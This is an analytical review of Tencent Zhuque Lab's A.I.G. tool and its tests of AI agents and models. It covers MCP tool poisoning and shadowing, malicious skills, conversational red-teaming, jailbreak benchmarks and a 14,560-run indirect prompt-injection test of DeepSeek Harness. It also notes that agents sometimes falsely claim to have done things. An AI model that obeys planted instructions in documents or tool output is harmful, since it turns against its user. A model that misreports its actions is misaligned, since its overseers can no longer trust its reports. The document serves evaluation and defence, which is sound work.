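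Distinguishing four kinds of evidence is useful, but tying each kind to one layer works less well, and A.I.G. doesn't follow that pairing strictly. Its infrastructure scan includes an agent that loads web pages and assesses screenshots of them, although the lab argues that fixed rules suit this layer better. Its test of live MCP servers depends on what the tools return, which is behavioural evidence. Its skill audit begins with a search for suspicious strings, which is close to matching signatures. The layers also match the kinds of evidence partly by definition, because Yang and colleagues characterise each layer by the weakest evidence that can establish a flaw there.

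The line between agent and model is the most doubtful. *ActBench* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 ordinary tasks with planted attacks. When the agent software was always OpenClaw, attacks succeeded in between 10.1% of runs (with Claude Opus 4.8) and 94.4% (with DeepSeek-v4-Pro). When the model was always DeepSeek-v4-Pro and the agent software changed, the range was only 73.7% to 94.4%. So a test of an agent's behaviour is to a large extent a test of its model, and an owner who catches an agent leaking data may not know whether to change the model or the agent software.

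An agent's response to the same attack can also vary between runs. With Qwen3.7-max, 37.7% of the attacks worked on the first run, but 54.7% worked at least once in three runs. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe, although a single successful attack is enough to prove that it is vulnerable.

### Servers and tools

At the infrastructure layer, A.I.G. identifies AI software from a server's responses, reads the version number if it can, and looks for known flaws. Yang and colleagues count 75 components and 1,443 vulnerability rules. Of these rules, 87 (6%) have no version condition, so they fire as soon as A.I.G. recognises the software. Some of them describe flaws that affect every version, but others may raise a false alarm on a safe one. The remaining rules also fire on recognition alone if A.I.G. can't read the version. A.I.G. can also miss flaws, because it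 treats software labelled "latest" as newer than any flaw, even if the owner installed it a year ago. The most reliable rules check the exposure directly, such as by requesting a configuration file and confirming that it contains a password. A.I.G. itself has no login, and Tencent warns users not to put it on a public network.

An MCP server needs closer reading, because its flaws may be unique to its own code. When the source code is available, A.I.G. audits it in three stages:

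1. A language model surveys the project and works out what it does.
2. It reads the code for flaws, for example by following a value from the network to the point where the program runs it as a command.
3. It reviews the suspected flaws, discards false alarms and writes up the rest, with evidence, a severity rating and a suggested fix.

Within each stage, the model opens a file or runs a search, then uses the result to choose what to examine next, up to a fixed number of rounds. In a large project, the conversation would exceed the amount of text the model can handle, so A.I.G. replaces the older parts with a summary. It can also use a cheap model for simple sorting and an expensive one for difficult judgements.

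The lab calls its instructions to the auditor "Prompt-as-Rule". Each rule describes a flaw in ordinary language and lists code patterns that suggest it, along with cases the auditor should not report. Some of the ten rules cover flaws familiar to any code reviewer, such as hardcoded passwords. Others cover flaws specific to MCP. An agent's model reads the description of each tool and tends to follow instructions in it. In tool poisoning, the maker of a weather tool could add a line to its description telling the model to recommend a certain brand of umbrella. In tool shadowing, the weather tool's description would change how the agent uses another tool, such as its calendar.

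The exclusions take up much of each rule because, in the lab's experience, language-model auditors fail mainly by reporting too much. One exclusion, which applies throughout, rules out flaws that an attacker can't trigger over a network. This removes a lot of noise, but it may be too strict for agents, because a malicious web page could get an agent to run a command that normally only a local user could misuse.

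Without the source code, A.I.G. connects to the live server and tests it in four stages:

1. It collects the name, description and input format of every tool.
2. It tests for malicious behaviour specific to MCP.
3. It tests for conventional flaws.
4. It reviews the results.

For each threat, A.I.G. picks out the tools that look dangerous, sends them several test inputs and judges only their replies. A reply containing the contents of a private database is evidence that the attack worked, but a log entry or reply that only repeats the attack is not, because A.I.G. wrote that text. A poisoned description is easier to check because the attack is in the text that the server shows to everyone.

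The live test may never trigger malicious code that waits for a particular date or user. A source audit can find that code but can't confirm that the operator is running the audited version.

An attacker could also target the auditing model itself, using a code comment or a tool's reply to instruct it to ignore a flaw or declare the scan finished. Yang and colleagues instruct the model to treat everything it examines as untrusted data. The surrounding software prevents a tool's reply from adding tasks or ending the scan, and keeps the model from opening files outside the project. According to the release notes, the scanning agents were hardened against indirect injection on 21 May 2026. These measures limit what a hijacked model can do, but it might still believe a persuasive comment that falsely calls a flaw harmless. The lab reports no test of how often that happens.

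### Agent skills

Users install a skill before an agent runs it, much as they would a browser extension, so A.I.G. inspects the package without running it. The inspection mainly checks whether the skill does what it claims and nothing more. Reading a file of passwords makes sense for a skill that manages settings, but would be odd for one that converts miles to kilometres.

A.I.G. first indexes the package, including its scripts, links and the outside components it depends on. A quick search then picks out suspicious operations, such as downloading a program and running it immediately. A language model follows up these leads by reading files, decoding hidden text and comparing the skill's behaviour with its description. A.I.G. can also check download addresses and files against Tencent Cloud's database of known threats. Finally, it labels the skill normal, suspicious or malicious. "Suspicious"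 means that the skill does something risky but the author's intention is unclear.

A scan before installation cannot detect later changes to the content behind a link, a limitation that Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in their own scanner in *SkillSecurer*. For example, a skill that downloads its instructions from a website could pass the scan and become malicious the next day.

### Testing an agent through conversation

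Testers often can't read the code of a finished agent, such as a shop's customer-service assistant, and can only talk to it. A.I.G. starts by asking about the agent's abilities. Four attacking agents then work in parallel, one for each family of risk, and each reads the last reply before choosing its next message. A final stage combines their findings.

| Family | What A.I.G. tries | What counts as success | Strength of evidence, according to the lab |
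|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Getting the agent to reveal its instructions, passwords or personal data | A real secret appears in the reply | Objective |
| Tool abuse | Making the agent misuse its file, code or network tools | The reply contains command output, a file's contents or a planted token | Objective |
| Indirect injection | Hiding an instruction in a document that the agent has to process | The agent obeys, for instance by writing a planted marker | Semi-objective |
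| Authorization bypass | Asking for another user's data or an administrator's powers | The agent hands over the data or performs the action | Subjective |

The planted token solves a common problem in testing agents, which is that they may claim to have done things they haven't. For example, A.I.G. can test whether an agent will open any web address an outsider gives it, which could let an attacker reach a company's internal systems. A.I.G. puts a known token on a page it controls and asks the agent to open the page. If the token appears in the reply, the agent must have fetched the page, because it couldn't have learned the token any other way. A program can check for the token by comparing text, so no judge model has to interpret the conversation. A missing token doesn't prove that the agent left the page unopened, because the agent could open it and never mention the token.

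The marker for indirect injection is weaker evidence because it is already in the document. An agent that quoted the hidden line to warn the user about it would produce the marker without having obeyed. A.I.G. also pastes the document into the chat instead of leaving it on a website for the agent to find, so the document appears to come from the user and the agent may trust it more. In August 2026, Zhuque tested DeepSeek Harness with planted instructions on a much larger scale.

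"Objective" overstates how reliably testers can confirm some kinds of data leakage, too. Language models invent plausible text, so an agent asked for its instructions may make them up, and an outside tester has no copy of the real ones to compare with the reply. In a test for authorization bypass, the agent may make up another customer's order, and only someone with access to the shop's records could tell.

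Every message to a commercial agent costs money and counts towards a usage limit, so Yang and colleagues restrict the number in several ways. If the agent doesn't seem to have the ability that an attack requires, the attacker sends one light probe at most. Otherwise it begins with a plain request and moves on to pretexts, disguised requests and finally open jailbreaks only if the agent refuses. Once A.I.G. has confirmed one example of a type of flaw, such as an agent giving away its instructions, it stops searching for that type. The final report includes the total number of messages.

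This is efficient if the owner only wants to know whether a leak is possible, but it doesn't measure how often the agent leaks. So an owner who halves the risk by changing the agent's instructions may get the same result as before.

### Scope and accuracy

On A.I.G.'s project page, Tencent advertises more than 100 components and more than 1,600 known vulnerabilities, but the technical report of the same month lists 75 and 1,443. The larger component figure may come from the 107 rules that A.I.G. uses to identify those 75 components. Yang and colleagues note that the infrastructure counts describe scope, not effectiveness. They compare A.I.G. with other open-source tools in a grid of features, where it has a tick in every column. They give no figures for how many flaws its infrastructure, MCP and conversation tests find or miss.

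Zhuque Lab tested its skill scanner on SkillTrustBench, a benchmark it developed with a university. The benchmark's makers began with 62,652 skills from online marketplaces and produced 5,520 test cases covering nine kinds of threat. Mecca and colleagues count 2,863 of the cases as malicious, 1,014 as suspicious and 1,643 as normal. Zhuque ran the scanner with nine different models and kept the scanner's instructions the same.

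Recall is the share of risky skills that the scanner flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal skills that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged skills that are risky. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1.

Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an F1 of 0.985, and GPT 5.5 came last with 0.957. GPT 5.5 wrongly flagged 18.7% of the normal skills, though it was not especially bad at finding risky ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the normal skills but missed 3.6% of the risky ones.

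The published percentages all fit a test on 390 risky and 166 normal skills, about a tenth of the full benchmark. If that was the sample, the two leading models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.1, differ by one false alarm. Judging by the proportions, the lab's "loose" F1 score probably gives a scanner credit for flagging either a suspicious or a malicious skill.

Yang and colleagues say the spread in scores between models confirms that their procedure is cleanly separate from the model's ability. The experiment can't show this because it varied only the model. To find out what the procedure adds, the lab could also give the same model a simple request to check each skill and compare the scores.

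High scores on this benchmark should also be treated with some caution because Zhuque helped to build the test as well as the scanner. According to Mecca and colleagues, the scanner covers nine risk categories that match those in SkillTrustBench. The malicious cases are mostly artificial. Yang, Ying and colleagues found only 37 skills in the set that came from real marketplaces, and only two remained after they removed duplicates across six datasets. Some of the "normal" skills also have weaknesses. Mecca and colleagues ran their scanner on 130 of them and got 87 findings, of which human reviewers confirmed 74 as real weaknesses, though none looked malicious.

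Still, Yang, Ying and colleagues report that skill-vetter, a free scanner from outside Tencent, leads the benchmark on recall and F1, so the results don't simply favour the benchmark's makers. Other researchers have also adopted the benchmark. *SkillSentry* (2026), for example, used it to compare scanners.

Two outside groups have measured how well A.I.G. detects malicious material. The table sets their results beside some of Zhuque's.

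| Test | Model behind A.I.G. | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillTrustBench, run by Zhuque | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.7% | 6.6% | 0.985 |
| SkillTrustBench, run by Zhuque | DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.2% | 3.0% | 0.974 |
| Seven datasets, Yang, Ying and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 0.898 |
| Seven datasets, Yang, Ying and colleagues | Qwen3.6 | 87.5% | 13.6% | 0.891 |
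| Seven datasets, Yang, Ying and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.8% | 7.3% | 0.864 |
| ActBench, Yao and colleagues | Not stated | 53.0% | 11.0% | 0.646 |

The two DeepSeek rows are the fairest comparison because they appear to use the same model. A.I.G. missed about 4% of the malicious skills in Zhuque's test and about 20% outside it. It did far worse on one of the seven datasets, which has 95 malicious and 34 harmless skills from public marketplaces. Its F1 there was 0.16, so it caught at most 11 of the malicious skills. With Qwen3.6 it scored 0.79 on the same dataset, so the choice of model can determine whether the scanner is useful.

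Yang, Ying and colleagues also examined why A.I.G. missed skills. Of the 412 misses across the three models, 324 were threats that A.I.G. detected but then dismissed in a step the lab had added to prevent false alarms. In only 28 did it report the problem but rate it too low. A.I.G. gives a safety score and no verdict, so the researchers had to choose the cut-off (60 out of 100) themselves. A different cut-off would have caught few of the missed skills.

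Results from the same study fit poorly with the lab's rule about using the cheapest sufficient method. With Qwen3.6, A.I.G. cost about 0.47 cents per skill, four times as much as skill-vetter, which scored higher (0.943 against 0.891). A.I.G. was at some disadvantage because the researchers had turned off Qwen's reasoning mode for it after single audits took more than 1,000 seconds.

The ActBench result looks worse but is less relevant to skills, because Yao and colleagues tested the scanners on files from their agent tasks. An attack in these files might be in a note in an accounting record, and many of the attacks do harm only once an agent acts on them. Cisco's scanner caught 90.0% of the malicious cases under the same conditions, though it wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which draws on 13 public sources, similarly found that existing skill scanners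 keep false alarms down largely by missing malicious skills.

False alarms matter because ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, runs A.I.G. on the skills it lists. Yang, Ying and colleagues collected 83,473 of these audits and found that 28.0% of the skills had at least one finding rated high or worse. Malicious skills are probably much rarer. If 100 of every 10,000 skills were malicious, a scanner that matched A.I.G.'s detection and false-alarm rates with DeepSeek would catch about 80 of them and also flag about 720 harmless skills, so nine out of ten warnings would be wrong. That is tolerable if a person reviews the warnings, but not if the marketplace automatically removes every flagged skill.

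## How Zhuque Lab measures resistance to jailbreaks

The last of Zhuque Lab's four layers is the model itself, which A.I.G. tests with jailbreaks. A single successful jailbreak proves little, since the lab says even the best models keep getting jailbroken. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the evaluation as a benchmark, which is more useful because it shows how often jailbreaks succeed and which kinds work.

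### Simulator, target and judge

A test uses up to three language models: a simulator that writes or rewrites the attacks, a target that answers them, and a judge that decides whether each attack worked. Attacks that only encode a request don't need the simulator. Zhuque built this part of A.I.G. on DeepTeam, an open-source red-teaming project, and took many of the attacks from published research. Yang and colleagues claim credit for combining the attacks in one tool, not for inventing new ones.

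The user chooses a harm, an attack class and a measure of success. For example, a bank might want to know whether the model behind its chatbot would disclose people's personal details. It could pick privacy as the harm, role play as the attack and a judge specialised in personal data. The simulator would rewrite each plain request as a role-play scene and check that it still asked for the same thing. The judge would then read the request together with the target model's reply and return a verdict.

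At the end, A.I.G. reports an attack success rate for each combination of harm and attack, along with an overall safety score. It also records every attempt. According to *AI-Infra-Guard*, Cankurt's review of the tool, the interface shows the original request, the rewritten attack and the model's answer separately. These records are arguably more valuable than the score, because a sceptical reader can check them for the judge's mistakes.

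### The attacks

Some attacks use encoding or wordplay to disguise a forbidden request, and are meant to let the model interpret the request without detecting that it is forbidden. Others invent a role for the model or claim an authority that the user doesn't have. In multi-turn attacks, the simulator chooses each message based on the model's last reply.

An ordinary program can do the encoding for free and produce the same text every time, whereas attacks written by the simulator cost money and vary from run to run. A more capable simulator probably also writes more effective attacks, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which model wrote them.

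Measured resistance also depends on when each attack stops. One multi-turn attack returns to an earlier point in the conversation after a refusal, up to a fixed number of times. Another explores different lines of conversation until its time runs out, so a model that answers slowly faces fewer attacks and may look safer than it is. A third tries many variations of a request and stops at the first one the model doesn't refuse, even though an answer that isn't a refusal can still be harmless.

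The set of attacks also changes quickly. Tencent added 26 attacks on 21 May 2026 and nine on 18 June, and Cankurt reports four more in the 30 July release. A model tested in early May would therefore have faced quite a different set from one tested in August. Tencent also changed A.I.G.'s security scoring on 11 June, so overall scores from before and after that date may not be comparable.

### Sixteen datasets

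The harmful requests come from 16 datasets, with about 7,248 prompts in all.

| Dataset | Prompts | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| cnsafe | 3,030 | 41.8% |
| safebench | 2,300 | 31.7% |
| advbench | 520 | 7.2% |
| unethical-behavior | 200 | 2.8% |
| JailBench-Tiny | 133 | 1.8% |
| misinformation | 123 | 1.7% |
| JADE-db-v3.0 | 122 | 1.7% |
| CBRN-weapon | 116 | 1.6% |
| copyright-violation, cyberattack | 100 each | 1.4% each |
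| violent, privacy, non-violent-illegal | 99 each | 1.4% each |
| HarmfulEvalBenchmark | 91 | 1.3% |
| ChatGPT-Jailbreak | 60 | 0.8% |
| JailbreakPrompts-Tiny | 56 | 0.8% |

The two largest sets supply almost three quarters of the prompts, which would distort any pooled result. If a user ran every prompt once and calculated a single success rate, a model that answered all the weapons prompts and no others would score 1.6%, while one that did the same with the cnsafe prompts would score 42%. Few people would consider the second model more dangerous. Separate results for each harm avoid this problem, provided that readers look at them and not just at the overall score.

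Because A.I.G. is open source, developers can read its test prompts before their models are tested. They could train a model to refuse those prompts without making it much more cautious about others.

### What cnsafe contains

Yang and colleagues list cnsafe without citing a paper for it. It is very probably CNSafe, a benchmark that Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*. The names match, the sizes are close (3,100 cases in the original and 3,030 in A.I.G), and the paper's lead author, Zonghao Ying, is also a core contributor to A.I.G. When the paper came out in March 2025, Ying was at Beihang University and none of the authors listed Tencent as an affiliation. Two worked for the AI security lab of 360, another Chinese company.

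CNSafe has five categories and 31 subcategories. Ying and colleagues based it on TC260-003, China's official February 2024 requirements for generative AI services.

| Category | Some of its subcategories |
|---|---|
| Violation of core socialist values | Subverting the regime, splitting the state, promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred, false information |
| Discriminatory content | Discrimination by ethnicity, faith, region, gender, age, occupation or health |
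| Commercial misconduct | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Infringement of rights | Harming someone's health, reputation or honour, invading privacy, misusing data |
| Service insecurity | Not scored |

The first category mixes politics with crime, and some of its prompts may ask for things that a foreign developer never meant its model to refuse. If the model answers them, A.I.G. may record a successful jailbreak even though the prompt didn't overcome any training. A success rate on cnsafe therefore partly measures how closely a model follows Chinese content rules. That is useful to a company launching a chatbot in China, but it is different from measuring resistance to attack.

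Political prompts aren't standard even in Chinese benchmarks that anyone can download. A.I.G. takes 122 prompts from one such benchmark, JADE-DB. SourcePulse's *jade-db by whitzard-ai*, an outside description, lists an address at Fudan University for people who want the benchmark's politically sensitive cases.

None of the 29 scored subcategories is named after weapons or hacking, though a few prompts about them may fall under terrorism or "prohibited content". A.I.G. relies mostly on its smaller sets for those subjects.

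Ying and colleagues did not score the fifth category, which covers inaccurate and unreliable answers in services with high security requirements. They decided that neither a judge model nor ordinary human reviewers could assess these answers properly without expert knowledge.

### Weapons prompts

The same difficulty arises with A.I.G.'s 116 prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A judge can usually detect whether the target refused, but is much worse at assessing whether a technical answer is correct. A confident answer full of errors would count as a successful jailbreak, although it might be useless to anyone trying to build a weapon.

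The opposite mistake, assuming a model is safe because it refuses all 116 prompts, is more worrying. The model could still contain dangerous knowledge that a different attack or further training might bring out. Refusals are evidence about the model's safeguard, but the danger also depends on what the model could do if that safeguard failed.

To measure that, researchers would have to study the model without its refusals, have experts check its answers, and compare what people can achieve with the model and with ordinary sources such as textbooks and search engines. A.I.G.'s jailbreak evaluation does none of these things. Even with accurate advice, a would-be weapon maker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

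The sample of 116 prompts is also small. Even if a model refused all of them, its true failure rate on similar prompts could be as high as about 2.5%, at the 95% confidence level. A rate that low still matters because an attacker can try repeatedly.

### Repeated attempts and mistaken judges

If each jailbreak attempt on a hypothetical model has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Testers could therefore accurately report a success rate of 2% if they count attempts, or 87% if they count prompts that work at least once in 100 attempts.

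If only 1% of attempts succeed against a second model, but its tester makes 300 attempts on each prompt, at least one will succeed on about 95% of prompts. Comparing this figure with the first model's 87% would make the second model look weaker, even though each attempt is half as likely to succeed against it.

A judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If the judge misses half of the successful attacks, the first model's result after 100 attempts falls from 87% to 63%. If the judge wrongly counts one refusal in 100 as a success, a model that refuses every time will also score 63%. A 1% error rate would be excellent for most purposes, but it is far too high for a test in which one success in 100 attempts is enough.

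Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula shows how large the effect can be but doesn't predict it for any particular model. In *Security Stress Test*, the research organisation FAR.AI warns that people can reuse a single fixed attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro for many different requests. If such an attack succeeds on one prompt, it is much more likely to succeed on the next. But a model that reliably recognises an attack may refuse it 100 times in a row.

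Judges make mistakes. When Ying and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-VL2, which handles both images and text, it often produced strings of repeated words and symbols. The judge classed these as safe, which made the model look more secure than it was. The researchers noticed because they also read some of the answers themselves. Developers can look for such errors with SparkShieldLab's *C-SafeQA*, a Chinese benchmark designed to audit judges as well as test models.

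Yang and colleagues report no error rates for A.I.G.'s judges, and users can choose their own judge model. The technical report nevertheless says that success rates can be compared directly across models. That is true only if the models faced the same prompts and attacks, with the same number of attempts, simulator and judge. Without these details and the judge's error rate, a difference of a few points between two models means very little.

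### Scores for named models

Zhuque Lab has built tools for comparing models but doesn't seem to have published a comparison along with the settings it used. Tencent's project page advertises the comparison feature, and the lab's September 2025 article shows sample reports for one model and for several. Neither the article's text nor the technical report's chapter on jailbreaks gives scores for named models.

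The nearest substitute is Ying and colleagues' study, which used CNSafe but not A.I.G. Two models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged the answers, and people checked some of them. The table shows the percentage of answers judged unsafe when the researchers sent requests without a jailbreak. The requests were apparently in Chinese for all seven models.

| Model | Socialist values | Discrimination | Commercial misconduct | Rights |
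|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Hunyuan | 2.0 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Moonshot | 2.5 | 14.3 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 12.4 | 6.1 |
| Doubao | 7.9 | 26.3 | 25.6 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.8 | 27.3 | 28.0 | 19.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 21.8 | 36.2 | 25.6 | 22.6 |

DeepSeek-R1's safety depended heavily on the language of the request. It gave unsafe answers to between 54.3% and 69.0% of English requests, depending on the category. Ying and colleagues report that the two DeepSeek models did worse in English by an average of 21.7 points, but nearly all of that gap comes from R1. DeepSeek-V3's average rate of unsafe answers was less than four points higher in English, and on commercial misconduct it did slightly better in English.

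DeepSeek-V3 was safer than R1 on plain requests but less safe under jailbreak attacks. Under attack, V3 gave unsafe answers 95% to 100% of the time in many categories, while R1 typically did so 80% to 90% of the time in Chinese. Ying and colleagues attribute R1's weaker results to its visible chain of reasoning, which attackers might exploit. This would fit the results on plain requests, but it can't explain why V3 did worse under attack.

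Jailbreak attacks on Tencent's Hunyuan had an average success rate of only 1.9%. This is lower than the average of about 3.9% for plain requests, which is odd because a jailbreak is supposed to help the attacker. A filter in Tencent's service that recognised familiar jailbreaks might explain the difference. The result is hard to repeat because the researchers tested "Hunyuan-turbo-latest", a name that presumably referred to whatever version Tencent was running at the time. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, since DeepSeek, for one, has moved on to V4.

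### Why jailbreaks keep working

By July 2025, Tencent Zhuque Lab had counted more than 700 papers on jailbreaks. That September, the lab published an article giving two reasons why developers had not solved the problem. In January 2026, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* still listed susceptibility to jailbreaks among the persistent weaknesses of advanced models.

Zhuque's first reason is that guardrails are weaker than the models they guard. The lab compares a guardrail to a primary school pupil supervising a doctoral student. Developers keep guardrails small to save money and time, so an attacker can write text that the large model can process correctly but the guardrail can't. The guardrail classifies the text as gibberish or a harmless story and lets it through.

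This is plausible and would explain why many disguised requests succeed. But Zhuque gives no measurements, and a guardrail doesn't need to interpret every request. It could block any text it can't interpret, though this would annoy some innocent users, or check the model's answer, which may be in plain language even when the question was not. Yang and colleagues also suggest another explanation for these attacks, which is that developers mostly use ordinary text to train models to refuse, so the training may not carry over to encoded requests. In that case, a model with no guardrail would have the same weakness. A developer could use A.I.G. to help distinguish the two explanations by testing the same model with its guardrail on and off.

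The second reason is that alignment is shallow. Zhuque says that larger and more thoroughly trained models revert more strongly towards their original behaviour after alignment, and that skilful prompting can bring back behaviour that alignment has suppressed. For the first claim, the lab cites *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which it describes as a best paper at ACL 2025. The paper's experiments studied further training and did not involve jailbreak prompts.

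Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, a stage called pre-training, and then align it with a much smaller set of examples. Ji and colleagues argue mathematically that a little further training weakens the model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pre-training data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model should lose its fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times faster. Their proof assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which they acknowledge is its main limitation.

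In one of two tests of the idea, they saved copies of three Llama models at successive stages of training on example answers. They trained earlier copies on the outputs of later ones, and later copies on the outputs of earlier ones. Moving a model back towards an earlier stage was easier in all 27 comparisons, as measured by the training error, although the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in the closest case).

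The other experiment is closer to Zhuque's claim. Ji and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B, on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of bad behaviour. Models trained on more good examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when trained on the bad ones. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

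Zhuque's summary of the finding about size and training is fair, though the largest model in the size comparison had only 7 billion parameters. The lab itself extended the finding to prompting. Further training changes a model's parameters and a prompt doesn't, so a model that is easy to retrain isn't necessarily easy to trick. Shallow alignment may well cause both problems, but this paper only provides evidence that it makes models easy to retrain.

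The paper's results matter most for models that anyone can download, because an attacker can retrain a copy. Ji and colleagues warn that better retraining methods would let attackers jailbreak models with far fewer resources. A.I.G. can't measure this risk because its jailbreak evaluation only tests the model's responses to prompts.

In Tencent Zhuque Lab's *[Open Source] A.I.G Releases Agent Security Drill SKILL* (2026), an article from June, the lab warns that a team can test its protection against jailbreaks and still miss indirect injection. This is another reason for an agent's owner not to rely on the jailbreak score.

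## The prompt-injection test of DeepSeek Harness

On 20 August 2026, Tencent's Zhuque Lab published a test of indirect prompt injection on DeepSeek Harness, an agent from another Chinese company. *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* reports that the attack fully succeeded in a little over 5% of 14,560 runs. The English version appears to be a machine translation and sometimes uses "tooltip injection" for prompt injection, presumably because the Chinese word for a prompt (提示) also means a hint.

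### The product and the test agent

A harness is the software around a model that gives it information, carries out its tool calls and keeps it working on a task. DeepSeek released its harness as open source on 13 August, a week before Zhuque's article. Every capability in it is a plugin, including the model, the tools and the sandbox, and developers can replace any of them by changing a configuration file. DeepSeek calls the release a developer preview and says the core plugins will keep changing. TechNode describes it as a competitor to Anthropic's Claude Cowork.

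In the test, the harness called DeepSeek-V4-Flash through DeepSeek's official service. The article doesn't give the harness version, and the date isn't enough to identify it. noze's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026), which examined the code on 16 August, found no tagged releases and nothing in the public code history that matched the newest downloadable package. Anyone repeating the test would have to rely on the code and data the lab has posted, which may not identify the version.

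Zhuque kept the harness's main loop, model connection and session log, and assembled them as DeepSeek does for its own tests. It then added a plugin with 14 tools. Six of them read web pages, documents, emails, a knowledge base, skills and chat messages. The other eight simulated sensitive actions, such as sending an email, running a command or transferring money. Each simulated tool recorded what the agent asked for and returned an invented result without carrying it out. The lab did not turn on any extra protection.

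The test shows how DeepSeek's loop and model behaved with Zhuque's tools. This is a reasonable way to test an agent safely, but the setup differs from the product a programmer would install. DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* describes the harness as a coding agent and a platform for building other agents.

Zhuque calls the test "authorized and controlled". "Controlled" fits the use of simulated tools, but the lab doesn't say in its article who authorized the test. The harness's open-source licence lets anyone run and modify the code, so Zhuque may not have needed DeepSeek's permission. The word "authorized" is not evidence that DeepSeek took part or checked the results.

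DeepSeek's models compete with Tencent's. Public tests of this kind seem to be rare in China. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, calls it unusual for a Chinese group to publicly assess a domestic model's safety controls. The report covers tests that the Beijing group Fangcun AI ran in October. Fangcun said that DeepSeek had given it no money, free computing or private access. Zhuque's article has no such statement.

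A poor result would embarrass DeepSeek, a rival of Tencent, but the two companies also have friendly ties, since Tencent Zhuque Lab's project page for A.I.G. links to DeepSeek's own list of integrations. Tencent has a more obvious interest in promoting A.I.G. The article advertises the tool's new feature for testing agents, due in September 2026, and the feature would have looked less useful if no attack had worked.

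### One run for every combination

In each run, the agent received an innocent task, such as summarising a web page, and the material for the task contained a planted instruction. The lab varied four things:

- **Wording:** the plain instruction, used as a baseline, and 12 ways of rephrasing or disguising it.
- **Carrier:** 16 kinds of material, including web pages, emails, spreadsheets, logs, code comments and skills.
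- **Form:** text, with the instruction inserted directly into the carrier's text, or a real file from which software had to extract the contents.
- **Goal:** 32 goals that required a sensitive action and three that only required the agent to write something.

The 13 wordings, 16 carriers, two forms and 35 goals make 14,560 combinations, so the lab evidently ran each combination once. That would be 1,120 runs for each wording, 910 for each carrier and 416 for each goal. All the percentages published for individual wordings and carriers fit these numbers.

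The test had no condition in which the agent had fewer or weaker tool permissions, so it can't show how much restricting them would help. The article's introduction names tool permissions among the paths by which risk enters an agent. It also names skills, which were one of the 16 carriers in the test.

A rule-based program and a judge model each assessed the record of every run. The program checked whether the planted text had reached the model, whether the agent had called a sensitive tool and whether the details of the call matched the attacker's goal. The judge model read the whole record and rated each attack a full success, a partial success or a failure. If the attacker's goal was an action, a full success required the agent to use the right tool with the right details. If the goal was a piece of writing, the agent had to produce a planted marker as its own answer, and quoting the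 marker earned at most a partial success.

DeepSeek's session log records everything the model sees, so the judges had much better evidence than the agent's final reply. However, the lab doesn't name the judge model or say how often people agreed with its verdicts.

### The main rates

The table gives the share of runs in each category. The denominators below the first four rows are calculated from the design.

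| Result | Runs | Rule-based judge | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | 14,560 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Partial success | 14,560 | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| Neither | 14,560 | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| Sensitive tool called | 14,560 | 4.4% | Not applicable |
| Full success, writing goals | 1,248 | Not given | 35.7% |
| Full success, action goals | 13,312 | Not given | 2.5% |
| Plain wording, text | 560 | 5.5% | 5.7% |
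| Plain wording, file | 560 | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Most effective wording, text | 560 | 16.6% | 17.0% |
| Most effective wording, file | 560 | 16.1% | 15.5% |
| Skills, both forms | 910 | 15.2% | 13.7% |
| Hidden characters, text | 455 | 0.0% | Not given |
| Hidden characters, file | 455 | 25.5% | Not given |

The judges counted similar numbers of full successes, but not necessarily in the same runs. For one kind of disguised wording, the program counted 13.6% of text runs as full successes and the judge model only 9.1%. Tencent Zhuque Lab recommends using the program's rules for large repeated tests and the judge model for doubtful cases.

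### Writing a phrase and taking an action

The three writing goals made up less than 9% of the runs but accounted for about 445 of the roughly 775 full successes recorded by the judge model. In those 445 or so runs, the agent wrote what the planted text told it to write. This is a real failure because the agent stopped following its user, but it did not send, delete or pay for anything.

The overall rate of 5.3% therefore depends heavily on the lab's choice of goals. If half of the runs had used writing goals, the overall rate would have been about 19% with the same two success rates. The 35.7% rate for writing goals is also less reliable because it comes from only three goals. If one of them had worked in all of its 416 runs and the other two had never worked, the rate would still have been 33%.

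The 2.5% figure is the better measure of harmful action. It represents about 330 runs in which the agent called a sensitive tool to do what the attacker wanted. The lab recorded 641 calls to sensitive tools in total. If each call came from a different run, about half of those runs did not achieve the attacker's goal, for example because the agent got an important detail wrong. Some of these failures might still matter to a real user, since an email with the wrong contents can do damage.

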